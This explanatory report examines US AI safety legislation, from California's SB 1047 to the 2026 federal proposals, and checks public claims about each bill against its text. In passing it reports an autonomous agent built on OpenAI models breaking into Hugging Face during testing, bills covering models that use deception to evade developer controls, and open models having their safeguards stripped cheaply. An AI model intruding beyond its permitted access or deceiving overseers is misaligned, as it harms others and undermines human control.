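# How online and press debate over AI safety bills affects what legislators and the public think

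## What do AI safety bills propose, and who argues about them in public?

An AI safety bill is a proposed law meant to reduce severe harm from the most capable AI systems, usually by placing duties on the companies that develop them. Such harm could include a cyberattack on a power grid, a biological weapon built with a model's help, or a system that its developers can no longer shut down. Legislatures also consider many bills on deepfakes, hiring software and children's data, which raise different questions. The best-known AI safety bill is California's SB 1047, which passed both houses of the state legislature in 2024 before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York have since enacted narrower laws. Members of Congress put forward several proposals in 2026, but none had become law as of early December.

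### What the bills contain

Drafters first have to decide which companies a bill covers. They target frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, but capability is hard to write into a statute, so they use money or computing power as a stand-in. Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, lists SB 1047's thresholds as more than $100 million in training costs, or $10 million for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), along with a computing threshold. The federal AI Kill Switch Act adds a revenue test, under which the company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

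Covered developers must write a safety plan, and most bills also require them to publish it. SB 1047 called for developers to write a "safety and security protocol", post a redacted version online, send a copy to the state attorney general and review the protocol every year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found much the same requirement in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies published safety frameworks as the centre of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models.

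Bills differ more on who checks the plan. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess each model before release and hire an outside auditor every year. Some federal proposals rely on private verification organisations, and one would put government evaluators inside the companies.

Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an official body when something goes wrong, but what must be reported depends on how the rules define "incident". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the Kill Switch Act with a Republican colleague in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security, but it covers only incidents that occur outside "structured testing". Broadband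 Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that definitions also differ between the state laws and a federal draft of June 2026. Unlike the state laws, the draft did not require actual harm for an incident to count, but it left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, which the state laws include.

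Many bills also protect whistleblowers, employees who report dangers at their own company. Liability is more contentious. SB 1047 would have held developers to the ordinary legal standard of reasonable care, which means doing what a sensible person or firm would do to avoid foreseeable harm. The attorney general could have sued developers that did not meet it. The strongest provisions let officials stop a model. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes one in the federal FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

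### From SB 1047 to the federal proposals of 2026

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. State legislators then shifted their focus from liability to transparency, which the Carnegie Endowment interprets as partly a response to the controversy over that bill. This shift produced SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025. According to Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

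Opponents of state rules meanwhile sought preemption, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. In June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee tried to tie a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported at the time. The full Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

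In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. The 269-page discussion draft would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws governing how companies build models. Most of the criticism was of the freeze. On 23 July the two introduced the draft's safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower bar on new state rules about risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewrite that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stronger state laws stand.

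Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious current frontier AI bills. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would now preempt stronger state laws. A fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further and would outlaw systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they compare its prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

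| Proposal | Sponsors | Main mechanism | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D); Obernolte (R) on the original only | Risk plans, incident reports and review by independent verifiers; no binding federal safety standards | Original introduced 23 July; summary of the rewrite out 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced 3 December |
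| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced development until a new department sets rules | Unveiled 23 September; Sanders plans to revive it in January |

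If any of the four bills has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors must start again in the next one. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Trump, who has resisted binding rules on the industry, will keep his veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which of the core ideas could make it into a final law.

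### How a bill moves, and where outsiders can comment

Most American legislatures handle bills in roughly the same way. A member introduces a bill, and leaders refer it to one or more committees, which may hold a hearing and then a markup, a session at which members amend the text and vote on it. The full chamber votes next, and the other chamber follows similar steps. Once both have passed identical text, the governor or president signs or vetoes it. Most bills stop in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into eleven bills partly because the whole draft could have gone to as many as eight committees, and that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

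Outsiders can take part at nearly every stage, and it is easiest before a bill is formally introduced. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* noted that Obernolte and Trahan asked for feedback on their draft. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states responded with a letter opposing the three-year freeze. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also asked for feedback in November, and Beyer said in the release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that they were still seeking input on the text from experts and safety leaders.

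People outside the legislature can also influence a bill through amendments. Anthropic, one of the developers that SB 1047 would have covered, suggested changes to it, and legislators adopted some of them. News events can prompt legislators to propose changes too. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add wording on containing AI models to the bill.

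Opponents' last chance to stop a bill is to ask the governor or president for a veto, and this often fails. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a committee hearing in March 2026 and requested a veto in May, but Governor Ned Lamont signed it. In Utah, by contrast, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The White House had written to the state senate's Republican majority leader in February 2026, calling the bill "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the letter with helping to stop it. That is a reasonable reading of the timing, but pressure from a president's staff on his own party is very different from the influence of a newsletter or a post on X.

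### Who takes part

Legislators also argue about the bills in public, and party doesn't reliably predict their positions. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047, and Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, two prominent California Democrats in Congress, opposed it. Pelosi told KQED, a San Francisco station, that the bill was well intentioned but ill informed, as Myrow (2024) reported in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models*.

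AI companies have split too. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic gave it measured support after legislators amended it. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, defended the bill. A company's position also varies from bill to bill. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), a company spokesperson said the draft would require testing, independent evaluation and security programmes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Employees sometimes disagree with their employers. Researchers and engineers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders and Casar ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial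 superintelligence* (2026).

Academics of comparable standing disagreed about SB 1047, so a reader learns little from hearing that "experts" supported or opposed it. Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, both at Stanford, opposed the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, supported it.

Investors and startup founders take part because rules on large developers may affect the firms they fund or the models they build on. Safety groups mostly want stronger bills, though they disagree about how strong. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits, while a new group, Irreplaceable, launched a seven-figure campaign in December 2026 to halt frontier development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed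 the June draft's freeze on state laws. Civil-liberties groups raise concerns about surveillance, speech and discrimination. Journalists report on all of these people and sometimes influence events, as Politico did with the leaked draft. Organisations such as trade associations and super PACs (political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections) fund much of this debate.

### Where the argument happens

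Three days in September 2026 give a fair sample of where this debate takes place. On the 12th Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk replied on X the same day. On the 13th Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that Congress could not rush AI legislation. On the 14th Trump, posting on his own network, Truth Social, called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". WLRN, which compiled this sequence, also mentions an Anthropic researcher who wrote in a resignation thread on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

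Longer arguments appear in newsletters, op-eds and podcasts. Specialist newsletters such as *Transformer* have small audiences next to television's, but they compare bills clause by clause, and members of Congress write for them. Trahan and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran both contributed op-eds to a *Transformer* series on the 2028 election. Open letters collect signatures to show that a view has significant support. Short videos reach people who would never read a bill summary. Campaign groups draft form letters, which residents send to legislators under their own names. These are one kind of constituent contact, the general term for letters, calls, emails and messages from the people a legislator represents. Much lobbying stays private, and the letter to Utah's majority leader shows that a legislator may not be weighing the most visible argument.

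### Attention, belief and support

Public debate over a bill can have at least three effects, and people who say a campaign "worked" often don't specify which one they mean.

Salience is how much attention an issue gets, as distinct from which side people take on it. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), published by the law firm Crowell & Moring after the November 2026 midterm elections, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is high salience, but the question combined frontier AI with data centres, which voters in many places were restricting by ballot measure. The figure also doesn't show which federal bill these voters wanted, or whether they had heard of any.

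Debate can also change what people believe a bill says. These beliefs can be checked against the bill's text, as long as it is the right version. In August 2026, it was correct to write that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own audit rules for frontier developers. The same claim about Trahan's November rewrite would be wrong wherever the state rule was stronger. Anyone alleging misrepresentation, meaning a statement about a bill that its text contradicts, therefore has to give the date of the statement.

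Support for a bill, meaning whether a person wants it to pass, does not always follow from their knowledge of the bill or their general attitude toward AI. A voter might learn that SB 1047 would not have covered a startup training its own model for $1 million and still oppose it because, like Ng, she doubts that developers of a general-purpose technology could know what the law required of them. Charlie Bullock, a legal commentator, knew the Great American AI Act well and thought it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged it "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026 that AP cites, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but people who hold that view could still support or oppose a licensing regime or a 15-day reporting rule.

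Evidence for one of these effects is therefore not evidence for another. A count of views or news stories measures only attention. An experiment that corrects a false claim about a bill's threshold can show that people's beliefs changed but their support for the bill did not. Attention can even hurt the side that generates it, because some likely supporters of an obscure bill may first hear of it through an attack.

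## Which criticisms of AI safety bills spread, and are they accurate?

Critics of AI safety bills raise four main kinds of objection, and only the first can be settled by reading the bill. Some make claims about what the text says, such as the false claim that SB 1047 covered a model costing $1 million to train. Others interpret unclear text, and careful lawyers could disagree about its meaning until a court ruled. Many predict effects, such as developers leaving the state, which can't be confirmed or refuted in advance from the bill's wording because they depend on how people would respond to the law. Some disagree about values, such as whether government should regulate AI models at all or only their uses.

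Speakers freely mix predictions about a bill's effects with claims about its text. In 2024, the prediction "This bill will kill open source" usually rested on a claim about one clause, which anyone could look up.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before Newsom's veto, identified four false claims that opponents had made about SB 1047. Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August 2024, so whether a claim was accurate depends on when it was made. The table compares five clauses in the 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed later that month, and in the text that the Legislature passed. In the table, an "operation" is one arithmetic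 step in training a model.

| Clause | 5 June | 20 June | Final text, late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | Same | Same |
| Fine-tuning threshold | Above 25% of the original model's computing power, the result no longer counts as a derivative | 3 × 10²⁵ operations, no dollar figure | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
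| Shutdown duty | Computers that the developer or a computing-cluster operator controls | "A covered model", plus derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| False certification | Perjury | Perjury | Civil liability only |

### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

In June 2024 Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, sent a letter opposing the bill, co-signed by about 140 AI startups. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes the letter's best-known line, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

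Y Combinator's claim was false, although the bill did contain a criminal provision. Developers would have had to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied. But as Brookings points out, a person commits perjury in California only by wilfully declaring something true while knowing it to be false. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury. The 5 June text also protected a developer who made a "good faith error" in claiming an exemption, as long as the developer reported the error in time and stopped running the model.

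Other opponents described the clause correctly. In *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) warned that developers could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator. The *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) from the NVCA, the venture capital industry's trade association, uses almost the same words. Both statements were right while the perjury clause was in the bill, provided that "misrepresenting" means lying. The firm also said that the bill would create civil and "in some cases criminal" liability for developers. Senator Wiener called this misleading because it left out that only people who lied to the government risked prosecution. His complaint about the omission is fair, but the bill's text did not contradict a16z's claim.

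Critics had a better argument about what developers would have to swear to. In a letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that a false statement is perjury only if it is wilful. But the certificate had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might cause, and the risk that the company's safety plan would fail to prevent them. An executive would be swearing to judgments about events that had never happened, and might fear that a prosecutor would later treat a missing risk as a knowing omission. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell clients to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less useful, and that legal bills would burden startups more than large companies. *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that even leading researchers disagree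 about which protections are "appropriate", a word developers would have had to interpret under threat of perjury.

From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, cited the state Senate Appropriations Committee's estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on jailing people because the bill expanded the crime of perjury. So legislative staff did take seriously the possibility that people would be jailed, but for lying rather than for failing to foresee problems. Brookings notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely.

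### Proof that no harm is possible

According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a critical account of a16z's campaign, the firm said developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* used the word "guarantee". Caltech researchers called the required level of confidence "virtually impossible".

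From 5 June the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Lovely dates a16z's claim after that change, and Brookings dates the Caltech letter's claim after it, so both claims were wrong. But Lovely overstates the rebuttal by writing that the bill "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance. Before 5 June, a developer who wanted an exemption from most of the duties had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. The word "reasonably" meant that absolute proof wasn't required, so a critic who wrote "guarantee" in May was exaggerating, but the exaggeration was based on a real phrase in the bill.

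The best criticism also targeted that exemption. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that favours open development, pointed out in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. Since fine-tuning can add almost anything to a model, hardly any developer could have qualified. The California Chamber of Commerce also objected that developers had to claim the exemption before training, when there was nothing yet to test. The Assembly committee agreed that this put developers in an impossible position, and its amendments removed the exemption. But the Chamber overstated the problem when it concluded that the rule would stop companies from training frontier models. The exemption was optional, and a developer without it could still have trained a model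 under the bill's ordinary duties.

### The shutdown duty and open-source AI

Developers of open-source models publish them for anyone to download and modify. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model. If that duty applied to copies on other people's computers, no developer could publish a large model and still obey the law. Fei-Fei Li made this argument in an August 2024 Fortune op-ed, writing that the "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community".

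The bill's text left it unclear whether she was right. The amendments of 20 June defined a full shutdown as stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy that someone had downloaded seemed to fall outside the duty because the developer didn't control it. But the phrase "a covered model" had no such limit, and a lawyer could have argued that a published model was still a covered model wherever it ran.

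The Assembly committee read the clause narrowly and told the open-source community that it could "rest easy". On 1 July, Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the amendment had made the limit "crystal clear". But legislators added the missing words in August, which would have been unnecessary if the clause had already been clear. Lovely calls Li's claim false, while Brookings calls it ambiguous. Brookings is closer to right, because Li presented a disputed reading as a fact. Brookings is less careful about the earlier drafts, which it describes as unambiguously limited to models under the developer's control. Until 5 June, the clause covered computers in the control of "a person", which the bill defined to include practically anybody.

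The open-source worry does not depend on the shutdown clause. House Science Committee Democrats told Wiener that if the original developer had to answer for what others did with a model, companies would stop publishing models, and the smaller firms that build on them would lose out. The Assembly committee's analysis partly supports this. Under the June text, a developer stayed responsible for versions that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI said that its models began to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), which is about one 65-millionth of the 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4, according to leaked figures. The committee doubted that any developer could vouch for a model's safety across such a wide range of later changes.

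Brookings also accepts part of this criticism. People have stripped the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model without restriction was not reasonable care. A jury could already reach the same result under ordinary negligence law, so it is hard to tell how much the bill itself would add. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, took a moderate position. It accepted shared responsibility for safety but asked legislators to allocate it in a "tailored and proportionate" way.

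### Startups and academics

Brookings suspects that the most widespread misrepresentation was that SB 1047 applied directly to startups, small businesses and academics. Li, for instance, wrote that it would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them predict every use of their models. By then the bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the computing power used for the most advanced models of the day, and at a cost of more than $100 million, which no budding coder could afford.

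Critics writing before 5 June had a better case. The earlier text contained no dollar figure and covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. As training methods improved, that test could have covered quite cheap models.

Andreessen Horowitz's letter of 2 August cites section numbers, so its claims can be checked against the bill. The firm wrote that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". This was literally correct on that date, because the fine-tuning threshold was a quantity of computing power with no dollar figure attached. (At the bill's ratio of 10²⁶ operations to $100 million, fine-tuning at the threshold would have cost about $30 million.) Brookings nevertheless lists the claim among the misrepresentations. The firm also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject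 to the law. That was wrong under the bill's text, because the duties fell on developers, and a person became a developer only by training or fine-tuning above the thresholds.

According to a third passage in the letter, "at least three existing models" exceed the fine-tuning threshold, namely Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. This misreads the bill, because the threshold applied to computing power used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. The three models were trained from scratch with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so SB 1047 would not have covered any of them.

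The firm's concerns about the future were better founded. From 2027, a new state body could have changed the computing thresholds, and the June text set no minimum dollar cost for the fine-tuning threshold. The letter's complaint that this power had no "guardrails" was wrong, since the regulator had to follow scientific evidence and accepted standards and could not change the $100 million figure. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face made the most careful argument about the bill's effect on academics. He told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models, and that the bill's drafters seemed to have only companies in mind.

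### Supporters' claims under the same test

Wiener's letter of 1 July was right about perjury, but several of his other claims were inaccurate or incomplete. He wrote that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups", but its thresholds were based on spending on a model, regardless of the company's age or size. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several startups in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. A startup that spent that much on a single model would have had every duty in the bill, though raising the money doesn't mean spending it that way. No threshold can rule out the prediction that smaller firms would suffer indirectly, through the models they rent or download.

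Wiener also wrote, incorrectly, that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The Assembly committee's summary shows that a court could order a shutdown in response to an "imminent risk or threat to public safety", and Brookings explains that until August the bill would have let the attorney general sue over negligent practices before any harm occurred. Goldman repeated Wiener's sentence in Fortune two weeks later without correcting it.

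His statement that developers would need no licence from the government was correct but incomplete. Under the June amendments, from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before releasing a covered model. The certificate wouldn't have been a government licence, but it might have affected developers in much the same way.

Whether the bill was "light touch", Wiener's favourite description of it, depends on the reader's values. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, told clients that the July text required a shutdown capability, a written safety protocol, annual reviews, outside audits and a report to the state within 72 hours of a safety incident. Fines could reach 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Readers will disagree about whether this is modest for a company spending $100 million on a single model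 or heavy for software that has harmed nobody. "Authoritarian", a word that some opponents used, is also a value judgement.

### Claims about the 2026 proposals

The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), about the bill from Sanders and Casar, is fairly accurate. Besides banning superintelligence, the bill as Reason quotes it bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, which is another listed trait. If that description is correct, the bill would outlaw some current models.

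Reason's claim is a reasonable reading of the bill, and the best evidence for it comes from the sponsors, but it is not certain. A court might decide that a model which automates some research tasks does not "automate the process" of research. In Sanders and Casar's summary, the new federal agency would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could alter a model and keep it. The claim also holds only if "today's AI" in the headline means the most capable systems and not every chatbot.

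Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) makes a much weaker claim, that the ban could "theoretically" cover the software behind ordinary computers and smartphones. The article gives the definition as AI "equal to or exceeding human capabilities", but the sponsors' summary continues with "across a broad range of domains or tasks". No phone's operating system comes close to meeting that full definition.

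On 3 September, when the sponsors first announced the bill, a widely read post on X stated that "All AI development in the United States will be paused". This was also wrong. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) correctly reported that the pause would apply only to advanced development.

Campaigners for stronger rules have used the same techniques. A petition on Civic Shout, an online campaign site, attacks Anthropic's leaked draft law. Its title refers to a "50-Death AI Safety Gamble", and it opens by asking how many people should have to die before the government can stop a dangerous system. A person who read only the title would think that 50 people had to die first, but a few lines down the organisers admit that the threshold is "for predicted harm, not actual deaths". By their account, officials who wanted to block certain models would have to show an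 imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

The petition's underlying objection is legitimate. Its organisers think regulators should be able to act on smaller threats than Anthropic's draft allows. But most laws of this type set a minimum level of harm. SB 1047, which safety groups supported, defined critical harm as "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage.

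### China, the patchwork and other predictions

Opponents of nearly every AI safety bill have argued that it would help China. In 2024 a16z set up a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development" and offered visitors a form letter to their legislators. The argument is strongest against an outright ban. RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026) is mostly invective, but it quotes Daniel Castro, president of a technology policy think tank, who argues soberly that China is unlikely to stop developing advanced AI if the United States does, and that losing the lead would have serious economic and security costs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for a federal AI agency since 2023, partly agrees. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a temporary pause might be necessary but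 rejects a permanent ban that binds only one country.

Sanders and Casar reply that their bill would make international agreements and export controls American policy, but this is an aim that China would have to agree to. Supporters of narrower bills can answer more easily, because publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents takes a company little time compared with training a frontier model. Researchers could settle the question for a given bill by comparing the delay it causes with the American lead. SB 53 has applied to the largest developers since January 2026, so they could start measuring its delay now. Polls on the trade-off, which a later section examines, show what people would accept but not whether the trade-off exists.

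The patchwork argument is that if fifty states write different AI rules, companies that sell one product nationwide must either follow the strictest or build different versions. Policy analysts such as Adam Thierer add that California and New York would in effect legislate for everyone else. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, responds with bill counts. Of 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, governors had signed 219 by mid-August, and 62% of those came from states that Trump won. A tracker limited to general rules for private companies listed 56 bills, six of which had passed.

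These figures rebut the claim that there are a thousand AI laws, but not the more serious argument that two conflicting laws in two large states would be enough to cause trouble. The count also stopped before California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted the RAISE Act, the two state laws that matter most to frontier developers. A better test would be whether one safety plan and one reporting system could satisfy all the frontier laws. One safety plan seems mostly sufficient, since the states ask for much the same thing, but the audits in Illinois are a substantial extra requirement.

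Critics kept predicting that SB 1047 would harm small firms after the false claim that it covered them had faded. Companies that build software on someone else's model would suffer if the model's developer raised prices, stopped publishing models or left the market. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had both announced they would withhold AI models from the European Union. Large companies do sometimes withhold products from places whose rules they dislike, but a duty to test and report might not have that effect. Supporters answer that the large developers had already promised the White House they would do this testing. Researchers could check the prediction by comparing companies covered by SB 53 with developers it doesn't cover, to see whether the covered companies start to publish fewer open models or charge more. SB 53 is milder than SB 1047 was, so finding no effect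 would be only partial evidence that SB 1047 would have been harmless to small firms.

Critics have also called the risks speculative. In *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) argues that if an AI system commits fraud, hacks a network or steals intellectual property, the government should enforce existing laws and fill any gaps with narrow rules. Andreessen Horowitz made the same point in 2024 about biological weapons and cyberattacks. The underlying principle is sound, because legislators who write rules for a danger nobody has observed can't tell whether the rules work, and they use time they could spend on deepfakes or scams, as House Science Committee Democrats suggested when they asked Wiener to address "demonstrable risks".

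Supporters of the bills usually reply that criminal law acts after the harm and needs a guilty person, while these bills try to prevent harm that nobody intended. The Assembly committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, as saying that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late. The argument has also shifted since June 2024, when the committee described its target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Two years later an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. Raus himself discusses the break-in as a real problem, although he concludes that defenders need better access to advanced AI. Incident reports and tests of what models can do would show which of the feared harms are becoming likely. The sceptics' position is awkward because several of the bills they oppose would produce this information.

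### Regulatory capture and hidden interests

Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. In the case of AI, the argument is that leading companies may welcome rules that keep rivals out, because a company worth hundreds of billions can pay the fixed costs of compliance more easily than a newcomer can. Goldman reports that many people suspected this in May 2023, when Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate AI.

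The claim of regulatory capture fits SB 1047 badly. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that by mid-2024 no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill, and all the major developers were lobbying against it or belonged to trade groups that were. Companies do not usually fight a law designed to protect them. Their opposition is not conclusive, since a firm can resist a rule in public and still gain from it later, but it shifts the burden of proof to those who allege capture.

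The charge of regulatory capture is stronger when a developer writes the proposal. In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would let the government block risky training runs. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The plan would bind Anthropic too, but this does little to answer the charge, because a rule that applies to every company can still burden the newest one most. Anthropic's support is also weak evidence that it wants to shut out competitors, since a company that sincerely feared its own technology would ask for much the same rules. Better evidence would be the plan's thresholds, an estimate of what compliance would cost a company just above them, and a record of which clauses the large developers wrote or removed.

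Charges about funding are aimed at the speaker more than the bill. In 2024 Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, dismissed a list of SB 1047's supporters as "EA just doing EA things". EA stands for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors fund much work on AI risk. One of the bill's sponsors grew out of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement. Supporters made similar charges in return. Lovely reports that Li's op-ed did not mention that a16z had invested in her AI company. Transformer notes that a16z and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI while claiming to speak for the little guy.

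Speakers' interests are worth knowing because a reader cannot check every clause of a bill and has to decide whom to trust. If a speaker conceals an interest, that is a reason to check more. But an interest does not make a statement about a bill true or false. Li's reading of the shutdown clause was arguable no matter who had invested in her company, and Y Combinator's claim about jail would have been just as wrong if a charity had made it. A stronger test of independence is whether a group has ever taken a position that went against its funders' interests. A later section covers how much money each side spends and what it buys.

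### Why some claims travel

The claim that programmers could be jailed was easy to picture and fitted into one sentence, but correcting it took a paragraph about wilfulness. The claim about open source was nearly as short, but explaining that clause correctly requires covering three versions of the bill's text.

Trusted speakers probably also helped criticisms spread. Lovely traces one example, in which a16z attacked the shutdown clause and Li repeated the attack in Fortune. Nancy Pelosi then cited Li approvingly when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi in its own letter. Each new speaker had more standing with legislators than a venture capital firm, and each could repeat the criticism without rereading the bill. Pelosi also relied on a letter from California members of Congress, who had told Newsom that the bill required companies to follow guidance from the federal standards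 agency, NIST. The 5 June text did require developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included NIST's, but the committee's amendments removed that duty two weeks later, so the members' claim was out of date by August.

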